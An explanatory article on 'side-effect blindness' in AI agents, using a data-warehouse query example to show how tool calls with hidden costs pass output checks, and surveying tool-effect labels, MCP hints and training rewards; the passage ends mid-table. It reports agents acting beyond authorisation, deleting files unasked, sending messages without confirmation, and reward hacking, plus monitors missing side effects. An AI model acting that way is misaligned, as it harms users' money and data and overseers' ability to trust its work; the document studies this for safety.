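# Side-effect blindness in AI agents: right answers reached through tool calls with hidden costs

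## What it means to get the right answer at a hidden cost

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools (outside software such as a database, a mail system or a payment service) and reading what they return. People mostly judge an agent by its answer, or by whether the task got done. An agent can pass that test and still run up a bill, charge a customer's card twice or alter records that nobody asked it to touch. "Side-effect blindness" describes runs like these, where the result is right but somebody bears a cost that the agent, its instructions or its reviewers did not account for.

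### One question, two paths

In a hypothetical case, a company keeps its orders in a data warehouse, a large database built for analysis, and pays $6.25 for each tebibyte (TiB, about 1.1 trillion bytes) that a query scans. The orders table covers 100 weeks and takes up 2 TiB. Someone asks an agent for last week's order total.

On path A, the agent makes three free look-ups and learns that the warehouse stores the table in daily blocks. It then writes one query that reads only the seven blocks it needs. On path B, the agent skips the look-ups and sends one query that reads the entire table. Both paths end in the same correct number.

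| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 4 (three free look-ups, one query) | 1 (one query) |
| Data scanned | 0.02 TiB | 2 TiB |
| Charge for one question | 0.125 dollars | 12.50 dollars |
| Charge for 1,000 questions a day | 125 dollars | 12,500 dollars |
| Answer | correct | correct |

The company is fictitious, but the way of charging is real. Under Google Cloud's *BigQuery pricing*, a customer on the default plan pays for the data a query scans, regardless of how many rows it returns. The first TiB each month is free, as is any query whose result is still in the cache. The example leaves out both exemptions because the thousand questions asked each day are all different, and even path A scans 20 TiB a day.

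A *tool call* is one request from the agent to outside software, so path A has four and path B has one. The *path* is the sequence of those calls, including their arguments (the details the agent fills in, here the text of the query) and their results. The *output* is what the agent hands back at the end, which is a number in this case but could be a file or a report that the task is done.

A *side effect* is anything a tool call changes or uses up besides returning its result. Side effects aren't necessarily bad, and one may be the purpose of the call, as when a user asks an agent to send an email. Both warehouse queries have a side effect, since both add to the bill. A *hidden cost* is a side effect that someone bears but that neither the agent's objective nor the check on its work counts. The 12.50 dollars is charged to the company's billing account, which the person who asked the question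 may never open.

The query on path B is also a *metered read*, a call that changes no record the agent can see but adds to a bill or uses up a quota. Google Cloud sells processing capacity as well as scans, and a company that had bought a fixed amount of capacity would not be charged the extra 12.50 dollars. The query would instead tie up capacity that other people's queries need, and those people would wait longer for their results.

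### Where the cost drops out of view

A cost like this can go unnoticed because the agent does not know about it, because the agent's objective does not count it, or because whoever checks the work does not look for it. These causes often occur together, but each can also occur alone, as the warehouse example shows.

A cost may be hidden only from the agent. Suppose the company instructs the agent to keep spending low, and an accountant reads the warehouse bill every evening, but the query tool is described only as running a query and returning rows. An agent trying to save money could reasonably choose one call over four, not knowing that the single call costs more.

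Agents often cannot see the side effects of the tools they call. Tool protocols have labels that mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) found that these labels often never reach the model, which sees a tool's name, description and parameters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of reported incidents, gives rougher evidence of the same gap. It concludes that neither users nor agents can reliably recognise what a tool call does to a filesystem. In one incident, an agent trying to fix a missing header file removed all the programs used to build the software. In the reports that show whether the user noticed the damage, the user noticed at once in 83%, only later in 10%, and not at all in 8%. People seldom report what they have not noticed, so the share of unnoticed harm is probably higher in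 practice.

Knowing about a cost is also a matter of degree. Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, built a puzzle world in which an agent may read records and then travel back in time once to change something. Whatever it has read stays true, so reading the wrong record, the trap, makes it impossible to change the fact it needs to change. Four of the five models tested read the trap record in a quarter to three quarters of episodes. For three of those four, a one-sentence reminder in the rules removed a third to a half of these reads, and the same reminder on every record removed most of them. The models could work out what a read would do but often failed to apply this when choosing what to read. Although the puzzle is very different from a data warehouse, agents could plausibly overlook a price stated early in their instructions in the same way.

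Suppose the agent now has full information because the tool description states the price per TiB. The accountant still reads the bill, but the agent's objective (its instructions and whatever its training rewarded) covers only a correct total. If asked, the agent could work out that path B costs 12.50 dollars, but nothing in its objective makes 12.5 cents preferable. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within what the user permitted, reports a result that is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it. On matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped at similar rates whether or not the extra action directly harmed safety or privacy. The harm may have carried no weight in the agents' choices, or they may not have recognised it as harm, in which case the problem would again be ignorance.

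Finally, suppose the agent knows the price and has instructions to keep it down, but its reviewer only compares the total with the finance department's figure. The agent mistakenly writes its date condition in a form that forces a full scan. The total is still right, so the reviewer approves the run. The reviewer's comparison is an *output check*, a test of only the agent's output.

Formal evaluations can also leave out such costs. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the data of a simulated company, held in a 941-gigabyte BigQuery warehouse. Each task's score is an average over what the agent files at the end, such as a forecast or a list of accounts to ban. At the rate in the invented case, one complete read of the warehouse would cost between five and six dollars, but that cost would not affect the score. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes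 a benchmark built to catch unwanted effects by comparing every change the agent made with a list of permitted ones. Its checker ignores reads, so Path B would pass.

A reviewer who checks the agent's steps may still miss a side effect. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tests AI judges, models that review another agent's work, on long computer tasks. GPT-5.5, the best judge on side effects, correctly labelled 24% of 232 bad side effects, compared with 78% of critical mistakes and 73% of misunderstandings. Two of the ten judges correctly labelled none of the side effects. A judge got no credit if it rejected a run but put the fault in the wrong category, so judges may let through far fewer bad runs than these figures suggest.

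By the definition above, a cost is hidden when the objective and the check both leave it out, whether or not the agent knows about it. An operator who states the cost in the tool description may find that the agent still takes path B.

### Older roots

Research on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards, described the problem well before language models could call tools. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) called it "negative side effects" and attributed it to the system's objective. Its example is a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. A designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out sockets or scrape walls, and nobody can list everything it might damage. An objective that covers one aspect of a large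 environment in effect gives no weight to the rest, so the system may cause a major disruption for even a tiny advantage on its task.

Their obvious remedy was to penalise the distance d(s<sub>i</sub>, s<sub>0</sub>) between the present state of the world and its state at the start, but this gives the robot a reason to resist all change, including changes other people make. Amodei and colleagues therefore suggested comparing the outcome with what would have happened had the robot stayed passive, though they noted that passivity is hard to define for a robot already holding a heavy box. Any such measure also depends on what the designer includes in the "state". For the warehouse, the state would have to include the bill, because path A and path B leave the database records the same.

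Five years later, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, by Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, put more weight on what the system knows. It defines negative side effects as undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones, and argues that they can arise even when the objective fits the user's goals. Self-driving cars in Boston had a sound rule against running into obstacles, but they stopped for seagulls standing in the road because they lacked the knowledge that edging forward startles the birds into moving. The survey also separates observing an effect from recognising it as unwanted. For example, a robot may register the scratch it left on a wall but have no information that anyone minds. The survey adds that effects that leave the task completed, as the charge on path B does, are typically hard to identify at design time.

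How broadly to define a side effect is partly a matter of choice. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) extends the term to changes in what people know or believe. In the paper's simulated kitchen, a robot takes utensils from one cupboard and dishes from another, cooks, and puts everything back in the nearer cupboard because that is faster. The robot breaks nothing, but a person who then looks for the dishes in their old place loses seven points searching, and in a variant where the person checks only one cupboard, they never finish the task. The robot would have lost four points by returning each item to its own cupboard. An office agent that moves a report to a tidier folder can cause a colleague the same sort of trouble, which counts as a side effect under the wide definition used here, anything a call changes.

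A web request that only reads data can still have side effects, including charges. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), also published as RFC 9110, is a standard for HTTP, the protocol between browsers and servers. Section 9.2.1 defines some kinds of request as "safe", meaning that they are essentially read-only and the client neither asks for nor expects a change on the server. The section also gives examples of side effects that safe requests can have. Servers write each request to a log, which can fill the disk, and a safe request made by clicking an advertisement will often charge an advertising account.

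The standard bases the label on what the client requested, so the client isn't responsible for the extra effect. That rule is sensible for a browser, for example when a click charges an advertiser who has agreed to pay for it. It doesn't help a company whose own agent ran the query and whose own account is charged. The label was meant to let people run automated programs, such as the crawlers that build search indexes, without worrying that fetching a page would cause harm. Fielding and colleagues warn site owners that this fails if a web address deletes something whenever a program reads it, because a crawler that follows every link will then trigger the deletion.

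### Neighbouring failures

"Side-effect blindness" is a descriptive label, and the field has no settled term. Kovalenko and Redchych write that the worry about unrequested changes "has been studied under several names", including side-effect avoidance and reversibility. *Task Success Is Not Enough* uses "collateral damage" for changes outside what the user authorised. In its opening example, a user asks an agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, two messages match, and the agent picks one and sends it. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* describes agents acting "out of authorization" and reports this in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. These two terms only partly overlap with hidden cost. The warehouse agent had permission to run its query, so path B would probably count as neither.

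A wrong answer is a separate fault from a hidden side effect. If path B had also returned the wrong total, the company would have had two problems, and an output check would have caught only the wrong total.

Attacks are also a separate problem. In a prompt injection, someone plants text in a web page or an email to hijack the agent that reads it. Saisubramanian and colleagues exclude deliberate attacks from their subject, and the requests in *Task Success Is Not Enough* are all benign. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* includes both malicious injections and ordinary pressures, so its 19.2% rate does not describe well-meant requests alone. Nobody attacked the warehouse agent, which was answering a legitimate question.

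Getting the right answer at a hidden cost is different from cheating on a test, and confusing the two is the mistake most likely to cause trouble. Amodei and colleagues distinguished them, using "reward hacking" for a system that scores well by defeating the purpose of its objective, like a cleaning robot that switches off its own vision so that it finds no mess. In the warehouse example, the equivalent would be an agent that found the reviewer's answer sheet and copied the total from it. A reviewer could expose that agent by changing the data and asking again. The same check would not expose the agent on path B, which would get the new total right at a cost of another 12.50 dollars.

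## Listing what each tool does besides returning a result

The first job for whoever runs an agent is to list what a call to each tool changes or uses up, because neither the agent nor its reviewer can account for effects that nobody has written down.

### Effect types, idempotence and footprints

Kovalenko and Redchych offer a compact way to make such a list. They built a simulated office assistant with 18 tools for contacts, calendar, mail and tasks, plus a simulated online shop. They label every tool in both simulations with one of four effect types, whether it is idempotent, and its footprint. Each effect type implies a rule for how the agent should behave.

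| Effect type | What a call does | Examples | Rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Computes something from its arguments alone | Turn "next Friday" into a date | Skip the call if you already know the value |
| Read | Looks at records and changes nothing | Find events, search products | Don't repeat it unless a write has come in between |
| Write | Makes a change that someone can correct later | Move an event, add an item to the cart | Read the record before changing it |
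| Destructive | Makes a change that nobody can take back | Delete an event, send an email, pay for an order | Propose it and wait for the user to confirm |

Whether a call counts as a write or as destructive depends on its consequences. Sending an email only adds a message to a mailbox, but Kovalenko and Redchych class it as destructive because the recipients have read it.

A tool is *idempotent* if calling it twice with the same arguments leaves the same state as calling it once. An operator can't infer this from the tool's effect type. Cancelling an order is destructive, but cancelling it again changes nothing more. A second call to create a calendar event adds a duplicate, even though creating an event is easy to correct.

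The *footprint* lists the resources a call reads and writes, with placeholders for the call's arguments. For example, the tool that updates an event reads and writes `event:{event_id}`, and the tool that searches the calendar reads `event:*`, where the asterisk stands for every event. A program can compare the footprints of two calls to check whether they touch the same resource.

With these declarations, a program can check a run by replaying its recorded calls, without a human reviewer or an AI judge. It looks for destructive calls that the user never confirmed, repeated writes that were not idempotent, and writes to records the agent had not read first. In one set of test tasks, this check found 94 cases where a small model with no training on effects deleted something or sent a message without confirmation.

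A footprint helps only if it lists the resource that matters. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, describe an agent with 1,500 euros to spend on a trip. To save time, it books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel in parallel. Both calls succeed, the total is 100 euros over budget, and the agent can cancel the hotel but not the flight. The two calls would look unrelated and safe to run together if their footprints listed only the flight and the hotel. Listing the budget as well would make the conflict visible before either booking.

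### No place for a metered read

In this scheme the warehouse query is a read, which by definition changes nothing. On path B the agent runs it only once and breaks none of the rules in the table. The scheme has no field for the 12.50 dollars.

The simpler fix is to keep the type as "read" and add separate fields for the cost. Changing the label would not solve the problem. Kovalenko and Redchych count moving money as destructive, and nobody can take back a query charge, so a literal reader could call every paid query destructive. The agent would then have to ask for confirmation a thousand times a day, even for queries that cost less than a cent. "Write" fits a little better, since the rule for writes is to look at the state before changing it, which for a bill would mean checking the price first. But a reviewer who saw that label would reasonably think the query had altered the orders table.

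The same gap appears in a scheme for business software. In *Agent-First Tool APIs*, Pan and Hou (2026) describe a production system with 85 tools, each registered as "read", "write" or "commit" (for effects that are irreversible or reach beyond the caller's own area). They say that read tools have no side effects and that an agent may call them before it knows whether it will need the result. Their preview step, which shows what an action would change, applies only to writes and commits. An agent following these rules could run the 12.50-dollar query without a preview and without knowing whether it needs the result.

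Pan and Hou recognise that a single fixed risk label for each tool is too coarse. In their system, creating one support ticket is low-risk, but the risk level rises when the agent handles more than five items in a batch or overwrites published content. A tool's listed price should also depend on the call, because two calls to the same tool can differ in cost by a factor of thousands.

### Prices that depend on the arguments

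BigQuery stores each column of a table separately, and Google Cloud charges for the data in the columns that a query selects. Suppose the date and amount columns hold 5% of the data in the company's orders table, the month's free allowance is used up, and Google Cloud charges the standard $6.25 per TiB. The agent could send any of the following queries through the same tool.

| Query | Data charged for | Charge |
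|---|---|---|
| All columns, all 100 weeks | 2 TiB | 12.50 dollars |
| All columns, all 100 weeks, limited to ten rows | 2 TiB | 12.50 dollars |
| Date and amount, all 100 weeks | 0.1 TiB | 62.5 cents |
| All columns, last week | 0.02 TiB | 12.5 cents |
| Date and amount, last week | 0.001 TiB | 0.6 cents |
| An earlier query again, answered from the cache | none | nothing |

The earlier charges for paths A and B are for queries that select every column. An agent that also selected only the columns it needed would pay about 1/2,000 of the charge on path B.

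The ten-row query is an easy mistake to make because programmers often add a `LIMIT` clause, which caps the number of rows returned, to take a quick look at a table. Google Cloud's *Estimate and control costs* warns that on most tables the clause has no effect on the amount of data read. The exception is a clustered table, in which BigQuery keeps rows with similar values together. BigQuery can stop scanning a clustered table once it has enough blocks to fill the limit, which may reduce the charge.

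Google Cloud also offers a preview function that shows sample rows for free. A person at the console can click on it, but an agent can use it only if somebody has provided it as a tool. Otherwise, the agent has to run a paid query to see what the table looks like.

Under the same price list, a query that fails with an error costs nothing, but cancelling a running query can cost as much as letting it finish, so a time limit on the agent may not save any money. Each query also counts as at least 10 MB of data, however small the table. The charge for one small look-up is tiny, but an agent stuck in a loop would spend about 60 dollars on a million of them.

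The price can also depend on where the data is stored. Google Cloud has listed rates from $7.82 to $10.55 per TiB, depending on the region, for BigQuery Omni, which queries data held in Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. At the top rate, path B would cost $21.10 for the same query text and answer.

Google's Places API, which supplies details about shops and other locations, prices each request by the fields it includes, and one expensive field, such as customer reviews, can move the whole request into a higher price band. Cloud storage services typically charge for each request, and for rarely used data they add a fee for every gigabyte retrieved. An agent that opens a thousand archived files to find one invoice therefore incurs charges for all thousand, even though it changes none of them.

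### Why the result does not contain the price

An agent has little chance to learn from experience that full scans use a lot of resources, because a query tool usually returns only rows.

BigQuery records how many bytes it billed for each query, but it keeps that figure in a separate table of past jobs. It is worth building the tool to fetch the figure and return it with the rows. The figure isn't enough to work out the price, because the free monthly allowance, negotiated discounts and promotional credits appear only in the billing report. According to Google Cloud, some machine-learning queries also cost more per TiB than ordinary ones, and the job table gives no billed bytes for queries on tables with row-level security, which restricts the rows each user may see.

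The charge in dollars appears in the company's billing data after the query has finished. Google Cloud's billing export gives each entry one timestamp for the usage and another for the export. These can be hours apart, so Google tells customers to add up costs by usage time. By the time the charge appears, the agent has returned its total and the run is over. Unless someone adds the charge to the agent's instructions, its next run will start with no more information about the price than the last one.

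It is most useful to know what a call will cost before making it. BigQuery offers a *dry run*, which checks a query without running it and reports how many bytes it would process. The estimate holds as long as nobody modifies the tables before the query runs. For clustered tables it is an upper bound, so the real charge may be lower. Some paid services offer no such estimate, and an operator should note which tools lack one.

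### What the Model Context Protocol's labels cover

Tools may already come with this information. Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard in which a *server* offers tools and a *client*, the application that runs the agent, calls them. Since March 2025, the standard has let a server attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool. The project behind the standard explained the hints and their default values in a March 2026 post (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The last column below applies the hints to the warehouse tool, assuming that it is limited to read-only queries.

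| Hint | Question it answers | Value if missing | Warehouse query tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Does the tool leave its environment unmodified? | No | Yes |
| Destructive | Can its changes destroy something, or do they only add? | Destructive | Does not apply |
| Idempotent | Is it safe to call again with the same arguments? | No | Does not apply |
| Open-world | Does it deal with outside entities, as a web search does? | Yes | No |

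All four entries are correct, but none of them mentions money. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for C# programmers, explicitly leaves out the usage that the warehouse charges for, saying that read-only tools have no side effects "beyond computational resource usage".

Because of this omission, a client can follow the standard and still run the full scan on path B without asking anyone. The March post gives skipping the confirmation dialog as an example of what a client may do with a read-only tool from a trusted server.

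The Model Context Protocol also defines "destructive" differently, contrasting destructive updates with additive ones, whereas Kovalenko and Redchych ask whether anyone can undo the change. Sending an email adds a message and deletes nothing, so a server could reasonably mark its email tool as non-destructive. An operator who copied that hint into a list of effect types would record the tool as an ordinary write, and the agent would send emails without confirmation.

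The hints are also only advisory. A server can mark a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes files, so clients must not rely on the hints unless they trust the server. While the standard was under discussion, one of its creators, Justin Spahr-Summers, asked what use a client could make of a flag it couldn't trust. The project compromised by calling every flag a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it. The post advises developers to use firmer controls, such as restricted network access, for anything they need to guarantee.

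Even honest hints are useful only where server authors fill them in. On 27 July 2026, Trofimov and Novikov took a snapshot of the official MCP registry and asked all 9,234 servers with a remote address for their lists of tools. Just over half responded, listing 98,291 tools in total. Of these tools, 74.0% had at least one hint and 61.7% had all four, but a single publisher raised both figures by setting all four hints on every one of its tools, which made up 45.0% of the total. Among the remaining tools, only 52.8% had any hint and 30.3% had all four.

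A cautious operator would most like to rely on the destructive hint. It appeared on 65.8% of tools, but mostly on tools also marked read-only, where it has no meaning. Only 12.9% of tools carried it where it applied, and 3.1% were marked as able to destroy something. Leaving out the dominant publisher barely changes these two figures. Trofimov and Novikov did not call any of the tools, so their census cannot show how many of the servers' declarations are true.

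Their census also left out servers that people install on their own machines. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 of these at random and got 195 to start. Those 195 servers had 2,766 tools, of which 58.8% had no hints. Each server had labelled either all of its tools or none. If that pattern is general, an operator who finds one tool without hints can infer that the server's other tools probably have none either. Afsar found a lower rate, 41.5%, in a hand-picked set of well-known servers, so people who mainly use popular tools may overestimate how often tools have hints.

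More complete labelling would not fix the problem of price. Trofimov and Novikov list eight ways in which the effects of a multi-step job can go wrong, and what a tool would have to offer to prevent each one. The four hints do not fully express any of these capabilities. For a metered read, the most important missing capability is a way to observe or control an effect before it happens. Trofimov and Novikov suggest a quote or a dry run for this. The standard's next revision, in July 2026, did not add such a capability; Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to the hints.

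An operator who controls both the server and the client can partly work around this by recording what drives a tool's price in `_meta`, the field MCP tools have for custom entries. Ready-made clients will ignore entries they do not recognise, so the operator would have to write the code that reads them. A group of MCP contributors is also discussing whether clients should evaluate some hints when a tool is called instead of reading a fixed value. A price that depends on the call's arguments would need something like this.

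### Descriptions that do not match the tool

An agent relies on each tool's plain-language description to decide which tool to call. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* that these descriptions can be outdated, vague or misleading. They give the example of a tool described only as writing content to a file. Its code also sends the tool's name and the content's size to a metrics service. A developer might add this for ordinary maintenance, but on a confidential project it could leak private information.

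Their remedy is to have a program analyse the tool's code and list its effects, such as writing files or opening network connections. In a trial on a real third-party server, the analysis found effects that the server's protections did not cover. The method needs access to the code, which an agent's operator often lacks when the tool belongs to another company. In their design, the tool's developer therefore runs the analysis, and the server sends the results to the client. Even then, such a list would probably show the warehouse query as a network connection, which would not help anyone predict the bill.

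Descriptions can also become outdated as tools change. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed 19,099 MCP servers in the official registry for 89 days. Within 30 days, 3.3% had a change in their description text, and about 19% had some change to their registry entry over the full period. Bharti did not observe how the tools behaved, so these figures don't show whether the descriptions stayed accurate. A developer could change a tool's code and leave its description unchanged, even if it was no longer true.

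An operator should call each tool in a test account, check which records changed, and check again once the charges have arrived, which is safer than just copying the supplier's description into the list. The entry should also include the date of the check, since both code and prices change.

### A record for the warehouse query tool

BigQuery accepts commands that change or delete data as well as queries that read it, so a warehouse tool that passes on any text the agent writes is potentially destructive. The company can list the tool's effect type as "read" only if the account it uses has no permission to modify tables.

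Idempotence has to be listed separately for the orders and the bill. Running the same query twice doesn't change the orders, but it adds to the bill twice unless the second result comes from the cache. The footprint has to include the bill for the same reason that it had to include the budget for the trip-booking tools.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Effect | Read, provided that the tool's account cannot modify tables |
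| Idempotent | Yes for the orders; no for the bill, unless the cache answers the repeat |
| Footprint | Reads `orders:{columns, dates}`; adds to `bill:{project}` |
| What drives the price | Data in the selected columns and daily blocks, at 6.25 dollars per TiB; a row limit does not reduce it |
| Estimate beforehand | Dry run: divide the reported bytes by 1,099,511,627,776 (the bytes in one TiB) and multiply by 6.25 dollars |
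| Who pays | The billing account attached to the project that runs the query, even if another company owns the data |
| Last checked | Date, version of the tool and date of the price list |

The dry run would report 2,199,023,255,552 bytes for path B, which comes to $12.50, and about 22 billion bytes for path A, which comes to 12.5 cents.

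## Why improving an agent's path can favour hidden costs

An agent with the full record for the warehouse query tool may still take path B because of how developers improve agents. They train the model, rewrite its instructions or change the software around it, and they keep whichever version scores best. If the score doesn't include the bill, this selection can favour the expensive path.

### A score that prefers path B

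Suppose the company wants quicker answers and scores each run. A correct total earns 1 point, and each tool call subtracts 0.05. Path A uses four calls and scores 0.80, while Path B uses one and scores 0.95. Any process that picks the higher score will pick Path B, which costs $12.50, over Path A, which costs 12.5 cents.

Training does the same thing gradually. In one common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model attempts each question several times, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. If half the attempts take path A and half take path B, the average is 0.875, so training makes path B more likely and path A less likely. Eventually the model may stop trying path A, and training can then no longer compare path B with it.

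The company could correct the score by subtracting *w* points for each dollar charged. Path A would then score 0.80 − 0.125*w*, and path B would score 0.95 − 12.50*w*. The two scores are equal when 12.375*w* = 0.15, or when *w* is about 0.012 points per dollar. Path A scores higher at any larger *w*.

At that weight, the 0.05 points lost for one call equal a charge of $4.125, so a lower weight means the company would pay more than four dollars to avoid a free look-up. It is better to set the weight by asking what a saved call is worth than by adjusting it until path A wins, because the weight at which path A starts to win depends on the size of the table. On a table a tenth as large, the two paths would differ by only about $1.24, and path A would win only at weights above 0.12.

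### What happens to the things a score leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a general model of this problem. A person cares about several attributes of the world and wants more of each, but resources are limited. The person gives a robot an objective that includes only some of these attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to increase its score on that objective.

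In their first theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it further to gain something its objective includes. They add that this outcome "may not even be suboptimal", since the minimum may be harmless.

Their second theorem gives the conditions under which the outcome is certain to be bad. For any level of utility *u*, however low, the robot eventually pushes the person's utility to *u* or below if all of the following hold:

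- The person's utility *U* and the resource constraint *C* are continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. A state is feasible only if *C* ≤ 0.
- The robot's objective is continuous, strictly increasing in the attributes it mentions, and omits at least one.
- The robot raises its objective as far as the constraint allows, or without limit if there is no maximum.
- For every level of utility, the set of feasible states that reach at least that level is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, a big enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.
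- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. How far depends on *u*.

The compactness condition is necessary as well as sufficient. Where it fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct an incomplete objective that the robot maximises while the person's utility keeps returning to an acceptable level. They also show that compactness is guaranteed when utility and the constraint are both sums with a separate term for each attribute, each attribute always uses resources at some minimum rate, and the value of an extra unit, relative to the resources it takes, shrinks towards zero.

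Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. If no amount can go below zero, the best result is 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement quality would raise each to about 7.1 and leave the other two at zero, for a total of about 14.1. In their simulation, total utility rises at first and then falls, so early gains from a score that omits some of what the designers value do not show that further optimisation is safe.

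In the warehouse example, the company cares about correct totals, quick runs and the money in its account, but it scores the agent only on the first two. The theorem gives a reason to expect higher bills wherever the agent can trade money for a better score. It does not prove that a particular agent will take path B, because a real agent chooses among separate paths and its training stops well short of the limit. The theorem also no longer guarantees unlimited harm if something, such as a firm spending cap, stops the omitted attribute from falling far.

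Making fewer tool calls is at best a means to saving time and money, and scoring a means directly carries its own risk. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which reaching the real goal earns a large reward *M* but then makes the system wait a very long time. If the score also adds *M*/20 for staying at an intermediate step, the system scores highest by staying there permanently.

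### When the shorter path is also the cheaper one

None of this applies if the agent cannot get a better score by spending more money. Suppose an agent runs the full scan three times, with slightly different wording each time so that the cache does not help. Removing two of those calls improves the score and cuts the bill from $37.50 to $12.50.

Unneeded calls also cost money beyond the tool's price. The model rereads earlier results on every later turn, so one useless result makes each remaining turn slower and more expensive, as Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *CARE-PO*. Fewer calls can also go with better work. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) found that agents that reasoned at length and called tools sparingly succeeded in over 70% of their calls and did better overall than agents that called tools often after little thought.

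Counting calls is therefore a reasonable substitute for counting money when all the calls cost about the same, as with web searches at a fixed price. It doesn't work in the warehouse, where an agent can replace three free calls and a cheap one with a single expensive call.

### Rewards that count only the outcome

An *outcome-only reward* is a training signal that depends on the final result and not on the path. It gives both path A and path B a score of 1, so training favours neither, and the side effects depend on which path the model already tends to take.

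This kind of reward does not penalise extra calls, and models often make a lot of them. Ye, Yao and colleagues examined 221 runs by two sizes of the Qwen3.5 model on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, files and code. An AI judge found at least one removable call in 82.8% of the runs, and judged 68.0% of all calls removable. The share of runs with a removable call was similar for the two models (85.7% for the smaller, 80.2% for the larger). The researchers take this as a sign that the cause lies more in the training objective than in either model's competence.

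They counted a call as removable if the evidence for the answer would remain without it. By that standard, the three free look-ups on path A would probably be removable, since path B reaches the right total without them and they affect only the bill.

In *Learning When Not to Act*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe a small model that was rewarded mainly for success during training and then called tools even for elementary arithmetic. They call this "tool abuse" and note that it is especially costly when outside services charge per use. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) also reports that the number of tool calls grew steadily during standard training.

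Training can also reduce the number of tool calls. In *OpenThinkIMG* (2025), a system that uses tools to analyse images, the average fell during training from about 0.63 calls per example to between 0.10 and 0.12. *OpenThinkIMG* attributes the drop to the model learning to call a tool only when it clearly helped earn the reward.

### Rewards that penalise calls

The obvious remedy for excess calls is to charge the agent for each one. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, set out to find the cheapest path to a correct answer and measured cost as the number of calls, for simplicity and generality. They multiply the reward for a correct answer by a factor that depends on *m*, the number of calls in the run, and *n*, the smallest number that has produced a correct answer to that question so far. When *n* is at least 1, the factor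 is

sin(π*m* / (*m* + *n*)).

It equals 1 when *m* = *n* and shrinks as the agent makes more calls. A wrong answer gets no reward, however few calls the agent made. When Wang and colleagues instead added the two rewards together, the model learned to earn reward by making fewer calls without answering correctly.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5 models to answer questions with a search engine and to solve mathematics problems with code. A variant with a slightly different formula produced the largest reduction in tool calls. With a 7-billion-parameter model on the Natural Questions benchmark, it cut average calls by 68.3%, from 3.28 to 1.04, while accuracy fell only from 44.9% to 44.6%. The same variant lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy more, from 40.3% to 35.5%.

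In one reported case, the trained model replaced several vague searches with a single "information-rich" query. That is an improvement if every search costs the same, but in a data warehouse, a query that fetches more at once can cost more than the searches it replaces.

Later work found problems with this method. *AdaTIR* (2026) reimplemented it for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found that accuracy fell, in one case by 14.2%. Ye, Yao and colleagues reimplemented it at three model sizes. It worked tolerably on the 9-billion-parameter model, cutting calls from 8.26 to 5.01 per question with no loss of accuracy. On the 27-billion-parameter model, the agent had almost stopped using its tools after 300 training steps, averaging 0.01 calls per question. One weakness they identify is that the target comes from the model's own shortest correct attempts, so it gets stricter as the model makes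 fewer calls.

Several newer methods adjust the penalty to the question. Chen and colleagues force at least two of every 16 training attempts to do without tools, which shows whether the model needs them. They then multiply the reward by

*d* + (1 − *d*)e<sup>−β(*c* − *c*<sub>min</sub>)</sup>,

where *d* is the share of attempts that failed, *c* is the number of calls, *c*<sub>min</sub> is the fewest calls in any correct attempt, and β sets the strength of the penalty. On hard questions *d* is close to 1 and extra calls cost almost nothing. Compared with plain GRPO, this cut calls by 18% to 25% on three models and raised average performance by 7% to 10%.

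Ye, Yao and colleagues fix a call budget for each training task in advance. Their formula counts a repeated call twice and adds a penalty for evidence the agent failed to find, so that an agent cannot gain by skipping the work. On GAIA, the 27-billion-parameter model went from 10.66 calls per question to 5.20, and its success rate rose from 51.3% to 57.4%. However, much of the saving for the 9-billion-parameter model came from stopping runs that had been going in circles until they hit the 20-call limit. The AI judge classed about a fifth of the calls removed at that size as necessary.

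*Act Wisely* (2026) goes further by comparing call counts only among correct runs, and reports over 90% less tool use with higher accuracy. This rule avoids rewarding wrong answers for using fewer calls, but paths A and B are both correct, so it would still favour B.

The table below applies several of these rewards to the warehouse. It assumes that training has already included a correct one-call run, that the preset budget is four calls and that the total is the only evidence required.

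| Reward | Path A | Path B | Preferred path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| 1 minus 0.05 per call | 0.80 | 0.95 | B |
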